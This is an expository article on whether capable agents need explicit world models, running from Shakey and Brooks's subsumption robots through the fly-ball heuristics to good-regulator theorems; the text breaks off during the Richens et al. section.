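# Explicit world models and situated competence in robots and neural networks

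## What counts as a world model, and what is in dispute

In artificial intelligence, a world model is something inside an agent that represents the state of its surroundings, how they change, or both. In 1943, before the field existed, Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, begins its history of the subject with Craik. Some researchers hold that any capable agent must have such a model, while others think perception well fitted to action can produce competence without one.

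Two generations of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner show the contrast. Early Roombas wandered nearly at random and turned away when a sensor detected an obstacle or the top of a staircase. The Roomba 980, which MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) described at its launch, has a camera and software that compares images to map the home and locate the robot on that map. The map lets the 980 cover a floor methodically, and a more ambitious robot could also use it to plan a route to a particular room. Both machines clean the floor, but nothing in the older one corresponds to the living room. It has only situated competence, which is success that comes from continual sensing and from action rules fitted to a task and setting, without a central model.

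### State and transition

Both robots have a policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed, and any goal it has, into actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

where the action $a_t$ comes from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on the goal $g$ and on the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Having a policy is no achievement, since anything that acts has one. The dispute is about two further things. A state representation is something inside the agent that carries information about how the world is now. A transition model is a prediction of how the world will change after a given action, in symbols an approximation to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. In a neural network, either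 would have to lie somewhere in the network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input.

An agent can have a state representation without a transition model. For example, a robot might move one square at a time, north, south, east or west, on a floor of five by five squares, with its charging dock in column 4, row 2. A beacon sends the robot its own column and row at every step. If the column is wrong, the robot moves towards column 4, and if the column is right, it moves towards row 2. The two numbers in its memory are a perfectly accurate state representation, but nothing in the robot predicts what a move will do. If there is a crate at column 3, row 2, and the robot starts at column 1 in the same row, it will drive up to the crate and keep pushing east until its battery runs out.

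Adding a table of where each move leads gives the robot a transition model. The table has one line for each combination of square and move, a hundred in all, and each line gives the square where that move ends. Once the lines for the squares around the crate are correct, the robot can try out sequences of moves in the table before making any of them, and a search soon finds a five-move route: east, north, east, east, south.

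The separation is this clean only because of the beacon. Without it, the robot would have to track its location by counting its own moves, which relies on a small prediction that a move east adds one to the column. Most real robots also have to rely on such predictions, because their sensors detect only part of the world at a time.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

An explicit world model is a distinct component that holds a state representation or transition model and that other parts of the agent consult. The hundred-line table is one, and learned systems can have one too. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built in 2018. One network compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers, a second predicts how those numbers will change, and a controller uses the result to choose actions. The model's location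 in such a system is known because the designers chose it.

An implicit world model is information about the structure of the world that an investigator can recover from an agent's activations or choices, even though no one built a component to hold it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a simple case. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one.

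A tacit representation is a belief or goal that correctly describes a system's behaviour although no separable part of the system stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took his example from a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins (1986) explains in *Inexplicit Information* how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move, and its scoring, written for the middle and end of the game, rewards aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces have no acceptable moves and the program brings out its queen far too soon.

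Whether this counts as a representation is contested. Cummins would not say that the program believes anything about its queen, because executing a rule is different from having the rule available as a premise in reasoning. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term more broadly. A pocket calculator does not look up a stored rule in order to add, but Spitzer holds that its circuitry represents how to add because it carries that information and has the function of carrying it. The disagreement is mostly about the word "representation", since on either view the calculator contains no stored rule for addition.

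Authors in this literature use "implicit" in different senses. Dennett used it for whatever follows logically from what a system explicitly stores. For example, a system that stores the sentences "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses the word for predictive structure inside learned representations with no standalone model of the dynamics, which is close to the sense above. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) borrows from the philosopher Martin Davies a notion of tacit knowledge that falls between explicit rules and mere conformity to rules. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is a candidate for a causal structure inside the network that an experimenter could look for, whereas implicit representation in Dennett's sense need not be. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025),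 a survey of robotic manipulation, applies "implicit world modeling" to any agent that learns to map its sensory inputs directly to actions. That usage gives every trained robot policy a world model by definition, so experiments could not test whether a policy has one.

### How a definition becomes trivial

Li and colleagues wanted a definition that an experiment could show to be false of a given network. Their illustration happens to be another robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room; a camera, the function $\alpha$, turns it into an input; the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into activations; the rest, $f_2$, turns the activations into motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains that model if some function $g$ reads the position off the activations and agrees with the function $\varphi$ that maps the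 real room $w$ onto the plan:

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

In practice, $g$ is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property of the world from a network's activations, and approximate agreement is enough.

As it stands, this is almost empty. If $g$ may be any function, an investigator can pick one arbitrarily, call its output the model, and define $\varphi$ to match, so every network has a world model of something. A complicated $g$ can also perform computation that the investigator credits to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the decoding function, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any deep network. Its experiments reached near-perfect alignment even on untrained networks with random weights. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues require $g$ and $\varphi$ to come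 from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The functions allowed for $g$ are often linear. Where the world is too messy for mathematics, $\varphi$ may be anything a person can readily describe. With these restrictions, the test will miss real structure that a network holds in a convoluted form.

Requiring simplicity does not rule out every trivial case, so a world model must meet further conditions. It counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. The grid robot fails this condition because the beacon supplies its position. Less obviously, raw counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geography and social structure, so finding a map of places inside a language model does not by itself show that the network learned it. Floris Takens's reconstruction theorem describes another case. Under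 mild assumptions, windows of $2n+1$ successive readings of a single measurement already contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole $n$-dimensional system, so a network that seems to have discovered the hidden dynamics may only have passed them along. One check is to replace the first part of the network with a random function and see whether the probe does as well.

The model is *emergent* if no simple function reads it off the output either. A sentiment classifier's model of sentiment fails this test because the task requires it. The model is *causal* if the rest of the network uses it. A probe alone cannot show this, because activation spaces have so many dimensions that some linear function will usually pick out a simple fact whether or not the network uses it. Showing it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing activations to see whether behaviour changes as it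 would if the represented fact had changed. Radford's team did this when they held their neuron fixed. The neuron passes the test for the mood of the text but does not determine each next character, so Li and colleagues count it as causal but not causally complete. A model may also be *local*, meaning valid only for some of the situations the network meets. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

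Philosophers have had the same trouble with the word "representation", which machine-learning researchers apply to nearly anything between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to be a representation: the state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but it fails the second condition for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman's account is close to the requirement that a model be causal.

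Behaviour settles nothing under the criteria of Li and colleagues. A lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without error, and they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also leave out, on purpose, any requirement that the network predict what actions will do. Zidan and colleagues put that requirement first. Their world model is a learned function

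$$\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state and reward. It must respond to specific actions, it must run forward for many steps on its own output, and something downstream must use its predictions to make decisions.

The two definitions cover different things. The sentiment neuron meets Li and colleagues' definition but not Zidan and colleagues', because it doesn't predict the effects of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor clearly meets Zidan and colleagues' definition, but Li and colleagues point out in a footnote that such a network need not contain a world model in their sense. Other recent definitions differ from both. Zhu accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026)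 requires prediction but makes actions optional, and classes vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements, as primarily policies. *A Step Toward World Models* had classed the same models as implicit world modelling. The claim that agents need world models is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it concerns state or transitions, and in what form the agent holds them.

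### Need and legibility

One open question is whether capable agents need a world model. Oh's case for one is that intelligence depends on anticipating consequences, and an agent with a model can rehearse actions that would be slow or dangerous to try. Zidan and colleagues add that a model can be reused when the goal changes, but that small errors compound over a long imagined future and the policy may learn to exploit them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, built machines with no central representation. The question is hard partly because an agent without a built-in model may still have learned something like one. Researchers have reported map-like structure inside navigation agents that learned from reward alone, with no component for predicting the world.

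The other question is whether the tools that read neural networks can find discrete concepts in them, each with its own separable part. Even if competence requires an explicit world model, it doesn't follow that these tools can find such concepts. For example, the designers of the game-playing program AlphaZero gave it the rules of chess, which are an explicit transition model, and it uses them to search ahead. Lewis Smith (2024) observes in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that if AlphaZero prefers one move to another because of a search two hundred moves deep, the reasons may have no explicit representation in anything smaller than the whole system. They are spread over the search, even though the decision itself can be read.

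*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that produce identical outputs from radically different internals. In the good ones, a single mechanism handles each regularity. In the bad ones, the same regularity is split among disconnected pieces, and unrelated properties are tangled together, which makes the learned structure hard to separate. The claim that ordinary training tends to produce the tangled kind is a hypothesis, but the comparison shows that competence does not determine the form of the knowledge behind it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) trains for form directly, by adding a penalty that favours regular activation patterns. A discrete form does not guarantee competence either. The sentiment neuron is about as discrete as a concept can be, but nobody had shown that its network could predict the effects of actions.

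Not all of the evidence bears on both questions. A robot or insect that does a task without a central model shows that the task doesn't require one, but harder tasks still might. Theorems can establish that an agent good enough at enough goals must contain certain information about its world, provided their assumptions hold. Probes and interventions can show that a particular network represents the state of its world and uses that representation, as they did for Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game. Tests on unfamiliar problems then show how far that representation generalizes. Comparisons of robot policies trained with and without prediction measure whether a model helps, not whether it is necessary. The evidence on legibility comes from attempts to split activations into separate concepts, comparisons of what different networks learn, and audits in which people must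 judge what an AI system knows, aims at or will do. If a goal is only tacit, the auditors would have no distinct part of the system to inspect for it.

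## Robots and animals that manage without a central model

The designers of a hand-built robot know what they put in it, so nobody needs a probe to find its world model. The best-known robot with an explicit world model is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built and ran between 1966 and 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a rangefinder, touch sensors around its edge and a radio link to a large computer, but no arm. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes the model as the central part of the software, a single data structure that the other routines could read and change. The model held statements in formal logic that gave facts such as the robot's coordinates, whether a certain door was open, and which room a box was in.

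Shakey worked in a cycle that Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls sense-model-plan-act. Vision routines searched the camera picture for edges and located objects, and the results went into the model. A planner named STRIPS compared the model with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action was not yet possible, STRIPS took the missing conditions as new goals and worked backwards. It produced a list of ready-made actions, such as going through a door, which an executive program ran one by one.

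Planning of this kind can find steps that are useless on their own. According to Cyberneticzoo's history of Shakey, in October 1969 the team told the first version of the robot to push a box off a platform that the robot could not climb. Shakey located a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the box to the floor. Moving the ramp did not affect the box, so nothing would have led a robot that reacted only to the box to move the ramp.

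But Shakey was extremely slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that even on a very good day it took hours to form and carry out a plan. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, estimate that it probably never covered a kilometre in total. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the model, and relatively little into planning or acting.

It also depended on a world its builders had simplified. They painted large blocks red, grey or white so that the edges would show up on camera, left the floor tiles plain, and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows. They fitted dark baseboards, which the robot used to correct the error that built up as it estimated its position from its wheel movements. Almost nothing moved except the robot. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly shifted a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. The Cart,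 a similar robot at Stanford, failed when the sun moved and the shifting shadows disrupted its estimate of its position.

The fragile step was turning camera images into statements. When the statements were right, Shakey handled surprises quite well. Its executive program detected when an action had gone wrong, replanned from that point, and skipped steps that had become unnecessary by chance. Shakey's slowness is also weaker evidence against models than it seems, because the team's first computer had less main memory than a modern laptop processor has cache.

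### Layers in place of a model

Brooks began building robots at MIT in late 1984. He wanted them to work in ordinary offices at roughly human speed, while people walked past and moved the furniture. His design, the subsumption architecture, divides a robot by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a behaviour of its own, whereas in a robot like Shakey neither the vision system nor the planner can do anything useful alone. The designer gets one layer working, then adds another on top without changing the first.

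Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes the three layers of his first robot, Allen, which sensed its surroundings with sonar. The lowest layer, avoid, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance:

$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i}{d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th obstacle and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it. With a wall one metre to the left and a chair two metres ahead, the wall pushes four times as hard as the chair, so the robot heads right and slightly backwards. Allen stayed put if the total force was too small. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead while it was driving forward. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurry away.

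The wander layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the force from the obstacles. The explore layer used the sonar to look for distant places and steered towards them. The avoid layer kept pushing the robot off that course, so the explore layer measured how far the robot had moved and corrected the heading.

Higher layers take control by tapping into the wires of lower ones. A higher layer *inhibits* a lower one by blocking messages on an output wire. It *suppresses* a lower one by replacing the messages on an input wire with its own, which the receiving component processes in the same way. This is how explore replaced wander's random heading with its own while avoid kept working. Inhibition and suppression each last two ticks of a clock that ticks every 0.04 seconds in most of the robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If explore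 stopped sending messages, wander would be steering again in less than a tenth of a second.

Allen's sonar forces carried information about where the obstacles were, which makes them a state representation, although a very short-lived one. The robot did not predict what its actions would do, and its layers had no common store of facts to consult. The approach also needed very little hardware. Brooks's group fitted three layers onto a single chip of 256 logic gates for two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, which chased moving objects and stopped just short of hitting them.

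### Herbert

Jonathan Connell programmed a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to wander around offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks, and bring them back to where it had started. Herbert could store nothing for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour could not send each other messages. Each module received sensor readings and sent commands to a network, which used fixed priorities to choose the command that reached the motors.

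Herbert's modules coordinated through the robot's body and the room. A laser scanner found objects shaped like soda cans, and the module connected to it drove the robot until its arm was in line with the can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search once the wheels had stopped, without any signal from the scanner's module that a can was there. When the arm found a can, it moved the hand so that the fingers were on either side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the closed hand made the arm pull back. So a person could hand Herbert a can, and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

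Herbert navigated with rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It used one set of rules when its hand was empty and another, for the return trip, when its hand was full, so the distance between its fingers determined which way it turned. Herbert built no map and planned no path, although it seemed to an observer to be doing both. Its goal of bringing the can home was tacit, because no part of the robot stored it.

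Brooks reports some tens of successful trials at finding cans, more than a hundred pick-ups and many hours of reliable navigation. He reports the whole task being completed only in "one finale". The main obstacle was that the computer chips worked loose from their sockets at least every fifteen minutes on average. By designing the rules carefully, Connell also did some of a planner's work before the robot was switched on.

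In *Intelligence without Representation*, which he had finished by 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks concluded from his early robots that, for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way, and a robot does better to use the world as its own model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense the right things often enough. He also hypothesized, more radically, that most of an intelligent system should not be built out of representations, because they are "the wrong unit of abstraction."

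Brooks accepted partial models, in which each layer extracts only the aspects of the world that matter to its own job. He rejected a central model, the representation schemes of traditional AI, and explicit representations of goals. Many readers took him to mean that robots should have no representations at all, a criticism he called invalid. Some people also suspected that he privately thought robots would need a mixture of his approach and traditional AI, which he denied. He believed that his approach could eventually explain all of human intelligence, and said that only evidence would show whether he was right.

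### Catching a fly ball

People may also use the world as its own model. When a batter hits a baseball high into the air, an outfielder often starts running almost at once and arrives as the ball comes down. The fielder might predict where the ball will land and run there, but the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a simpler explanation in *Catching a Baseball* (1968).

Suppose the ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed $u$ and upward speed $v$, and ignore air resistance and the fielder's height. The ball lands after $T = 2v/g$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and its height at time $t$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$. For a fielder who is already standing where the ball will land, the ball's horizontal distance is $u(T-t)$. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance:

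$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{u(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2u}$$

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. If the rate increases, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it decreases, the ball will land in front.

For example, a ball with $u = 15$ and $v = 19.6$ metres per second stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the batter. The table gives the tangent for four fielders.

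| Time | Stands at 60 m | Stands at 50 m | Stands at 70 m | Starts at 50 m, runs back at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 3 s | 0.98 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The fielder in the last column keeps the tangent rising steadily and covers the missing ten metres in exactly four seconds, without calculating the distance or the time. This works because the ball's height always equals its horizontal distance from the fielder multiplied by the tangent. If the tangent has risen steadily, it is well above zero when the ball comes down, so the height can reach zero only if the distance does too. This argument does not assume a particular flight path, so the rule also works when air resistance shortens the flight, provided the fielder can run fast enough. Someone predicting the landing point would have to allow for air resistance.

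Several experiments suggest that people do something like this. For *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?* (1996), Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders, who ran at speeds that kept the tangent rising at a nearly constant rate. They passed through the landing place just as the ball arrived, rather than running there and waiting. In *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality* (2009), Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, which is impossible on a real field. The players' movements fitted Chapman's rule, not a prediction of the landing point.

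Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a different rule in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (1995). They argued that people judge acceleration poorly, and that fielders instead run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. Shaffer and colleagues later put cameras on dogs chasing Frisbees and found a similar pattern. The virtual-reality results went against the straight-line rule, but neither rule involves predicting a trajectory.

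Anne-Marie Brouwer, Eli Brenner and Jeroen Smeets challenged Chapman more directly in *Perception of Acceleration with Short Presentation Times* (2002). They concluded that people detect acceleration too poorly to explain how soon fielders set off in the right direction, though Frank Zaal and colleagues disputed this ten years later. There is also good evidence that people predict in related tasks. In a 2013 study by Gabriel Diaz and colleagues, people hit a bouncing ball in virtual reality, and their eyes jumped ahead to where the ball would be after the bounce.

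In *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated how an ideal catcher with a model of the ball would move when its observations are noisy. The catcher's movements matched the simple rules when it had enough time to watch the ball, but it switched to prediction when reaction times were long or flights were short. A fielder who follows Chapman's rule might therefore have no model, or might have one that leads to the same run. The experiments make it likely that people steer by what they see while the ball is in view, but they don't rule out that people have a model of where it is going.

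### Tasks that the situation does not settle

The philosopher David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), published in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as *Intelligence without Representation*. Kirsh reads Brooks as claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He thinks "concept" describes the issue better than "representation", because Brooks's robots are full of signals that vary with things in the world. To have the concept *red*, an agent must be able to recognise what red things have in common, consider that some other object might be red, and combine the idea with others. Herbert's can-finder responds to cans, but the robot cannot use the idea of a can in any other thought.

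Kirsh grants that perception can handle a surprising amount, including some tasks that seem to require reasoning. A player can solve a jigsaw puzzle from the shapes in view, without thinking ahead, because a correctly placed piece never has to come out again. Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined. It works only where the visible cues are enough to choose an action that will not cause trouble later.

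He lists five kinds of activity where those cues are likely to run out:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour has to be predicted
- preparing for things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
- using information that comes from somebody else's point of view, such as advice or a recipe
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity that nothing in the surroundings prompts, including much of language

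Most ordinary tasks combine planning and prediction with simpler skills. Pouring tea may need only good perception and control, but serving it to guests also requires working out how many cups they will need and whether the tray will stay stable while it is carried.

Kirsh's test case is a household robot that makes a midnight snack. A robot in Brooks's style might open the refrigerator and choose from what is there according to its strongest need, hunger or thirst. Kirsh doubts that this would work with a realistic set of desires, where taste, appearance, comfort and diet all count and no fixed ranking settles every choice. He also expects trouble when something goes wrong, because the same failure can have different causes that need different repairs, and a robot that only falls back on a simpler behaviour cannot tell which cause it faces. Finally, a hand that detects a Coke can by its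 streak of red will not work for picking up a coffee cup.

Brooks thought that reasoning was too slow for most of what people do. Kirsh replied that speakers choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, so at least some use of concepts is fast. Brooks had already answered the general complaint that his robots could not do some particular task. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he wrote that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. That is a reasonable defence of a young research programme, but it gives no reason to accept the 97% figure.

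Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio narrowed the objection in 1994 with the idea of a "representation-hungry" task, which Facchin explains in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. In such a task, the agent deals with something absent or abstract. Absent things, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, send the agent no usable signal. Abstract things send signals with nothing obvious in common. For example, the Pope's ring and robes look nothing alike, so an agent that treats both as the Pope's belongings needs something inside it that groups them.

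Clark and Toribio's own example comes from macaques. A monkey that has groomed a high-ranking female can expect her support in a fight, and other monkeys avoid picking fights with it long after the grooming is over. By then nothing visible distinguishes the groomer, so the others presumably remember. Clark and Toribio argued that every robot and insect in the case against representation had dealt with things that were present and easy to detect, though they did not claim to prove that tasks like the macaques' require representations.

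Facchin, who does not believe in internal representations, replies that the information an agent needs is generally available in its surroundings. The robot Herbert gives this view some support. After picking up a can, it had to return to a starting point it could not see, and it did so using a compass, the doorways and the position of its own fingers. But this worked because Connell had chosen suitable rules in advance, whereas nobody programmed macaques with the social order they have to keep up with.

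Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, objected to a different part of Brooks's case, the claim that AI research should start from robots. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Software agents, or "softbots", are cheaper to build and easier to experiment on than robots. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe the Internet Softbot, which acted through programs for transferring files and sending mail. Its sources of information included archie, an index of files on public servers, and netfind, which looked up people's addresses.

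A softbot doesn't need a camera. A directory listing is already a list of named objects, so the softbot can almost skip the step that made Shakey slow and fragile, which was identifying objects in camera images. It still has to plan, and Etzioni reports that work on a softbot for the UNIX operating system led his group to problems such as planning with incomplete information and mixing planning with action. Part of Brooks's case against central models was therefore about the difficulty of building them from 1970s television pictures.

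### Toto and the return of maps

Brooks's laboratory gave its best answer to these objections with Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built to find its way around offices. It had twelve sonar sensors and a compass. Its lower layers followed walls and avoided collisions, while another layer looked for landmarks such as walls, corridors and patches of clutter. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, an unused behaviour began to represent it and formed links to the behaviours that represented neighbouring landmarks.

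These linked behaviours were Toto's map. The behaviour for the robot's current location became the most active. When somebody pressed a button to send Toto to a landmark, activation spread link by link from that landmark's behaviour, adding up the path length as it went. When the activation reached the robot's current location, it indicated which direction to take for the shortest route. This happened again at each landmark until Toto arrived, without any part of the robot ever holding the whole route.

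Matarić's first version of Toto could build maps and plan paths. She then added expectations about which landmark should come next, so that Toto could find its place on the map again after getting lost. A rough estimate of position from the compass helped it tell similar places apart. Brooks took Toto as proof that his kind of robot could have predictions, plans and goals without central representations, and he repeats the point in *New Approaches to Robotics*.

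Toto did have a world model, though. Its map represented state by tracking where the robot was, and its expectations about the next landmark were at least a simple transition model. Matarić had built this set of behaviours for the purpose, and the rest of the robot depended on it for directions, so it counts as an explicit world model in the sense used here. Brooks could fairly say that it wasn't central, since no single program read or updated it. But Clark and Toribio could say that once the destination was out of sight, even Brooks's group had put something inside the robot to represent it. Toto also didn't address most of Kirsh's list, because its map was useful only for navigation.

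Household robots also started without maps and gained them later. Brooks co-founded iRobot in 1990 with two colleagues, one of whom, Colin Angle, had built a six-legged walking robot in Brooks's laboratory. The company's early Roombas were close in spirit to Allen, and the Roomba 980 later added a map. By then, building a map no longer took a large computer and hours of work. Kuipers and colleagues mention three robots at Carnegie Mellon University that had together driven themselves 1,000 kilometres through its buildings by November 2014. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Clark's 1999 prediction of such a shift, that inner models would become more evident as tasks became more representation-hungry.

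A working machine shows that its design is sufficient for the tasks it has done, in the places where it did them. Herbert is an unusually clear case because Connell chose the three-second limit himself, so nobody has to infer from the robot's behaviour that it has no map. A policy that a neural network has learned from data offers no such guarantee, because nobody designed its internal workings. But another hundred robots like Herbert would only add to the list of tasks that need no central model, and would not be evidence about whether making the midnight snack needs one. In 1990 Brooks thought that a theory able to decide between the two approaches was a long way off. The theorems that now bear on his claim work in the opposite direction, from an agent's success at many goals to what the agent must contain.

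## Theorems about what a capable agent must contain

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity under control, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby concluded that it was pointless to design a regulator without first building a model. Allen and Herbert look like counterexamples, since both did their jobs without an identifiable model.

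The proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby define a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They show that the simplest such regulators respond to each state of the system with one fixed action, and they count this set of responses as a model. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, objected in 2021 that the theorem therefore yields only a deterministic policy, which may prescribe the same action in every state. For example, a blind that stays shut in all weather makes the light in a darkroom perfectly predictable, so staying shut would count as a model of the weather. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues also object that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

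Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. Suppose a heater's power is proportional to how far the room is below its target temperature, and the room loses heat at a steady rate. The heater can replace the lost heat only while the room is slightly too cold, because at the target its power would be zero. To hold the target exactly, the controller must add up the error over time and keep the total once the error is gone. The component that stores this total is the internal model, because it holds a steady value without any input, just as the heat loss stays steady. If the disturbance rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator instead.

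*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the limits of this principle. Its classical form applies to perfect regulation of linear systems whose rules do not change, against a given class of disturbances. There is no complete equivalent for nonlinear systems without extra assumptions about their structure. The principle also requires the controller to copy only the source of the disturbance, so the controller need not predict the effects of its own actions.

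Ruffini's own theorem drops these restrictions but weakens the idea of a model. He measures the complexity of a record by the length of the shortest program that could print it. A regulator is good if the record of the world's output is simpler, by $\Delta$ bits, with the regulator on than with it off. The regulator $R$ contains a model of the world $W$ if knowing $R$ shortens the description of $W$, and $M$ is the number of bits saved. Given the observed record $x$, and a prior that favours short programs,

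$$P(W, R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M - \Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Each bit by which $M$ falls short of $\Delta$ halves this upper limit on the pair's probability. A low $M$ remains possible, however. The shut blind can turn a complicated record of daylight into a constant one, but a full description of the blind takes only a few bits, so it cannot share more than a few bits with the weather.

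### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) recover the 1970 claim by changing what counts as a model. In their version, an outside observer decides what the regulator is for and interprets its internal states as beliefs. The observer looks for a set of acceptable joint states of the regulator and its surroundings that the pair never leaves once it has entered. When the regulator is in state $x$, the observer takes it to believe that the surroundings are in one of the states that the set pairs with $x$.

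For example, a thermostat might either heat a room by one degree a minute or stay off and let it cool at the same rate. It switches off at 23 degrees and on at 20. In steady use, it is heating at 20, 21 and 22 degrees and off at 23, 22 and 21. An observer can therefore read "heating" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 22 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 23.

These beliefs also change as a reasoner's should. If the room was between 20 and 22 degrees and has warmed by one degree, it is now between 21 and 23. A sensor reading of at least 23 then leaves 23 as the only possible temperature, which is consistent with the new belief. The new belief is less precise than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information.

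They prove that an observer can interpret every successful regulator in this way, at least where the world is deterministic and time moves in steps. Unlike earlier versions, the proof needs no further assumptions, and it works when the regulator senses only part of its surroundings. However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective change with the evidence. Many simple robots fall between these extremes.

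This explains why Herbert was not a real counterexample, but it also makes the 1970 claim much less interesting. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the regulator. In the thermostat example, even the rule that the room warms by one degree a minute comes from the observer. The thermostat contributes only its two states to the model, and nothing in it predicts the effect of switching on the heating.

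### Agents with many goals

A shut blind regulates the light in a room very well unless somebody might ask for daylight. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their theorem on this kind of demand, asking what must be true of an agent that can achieve many different goals in the same world.

The world is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. There is no reward, because the goals come from outside.

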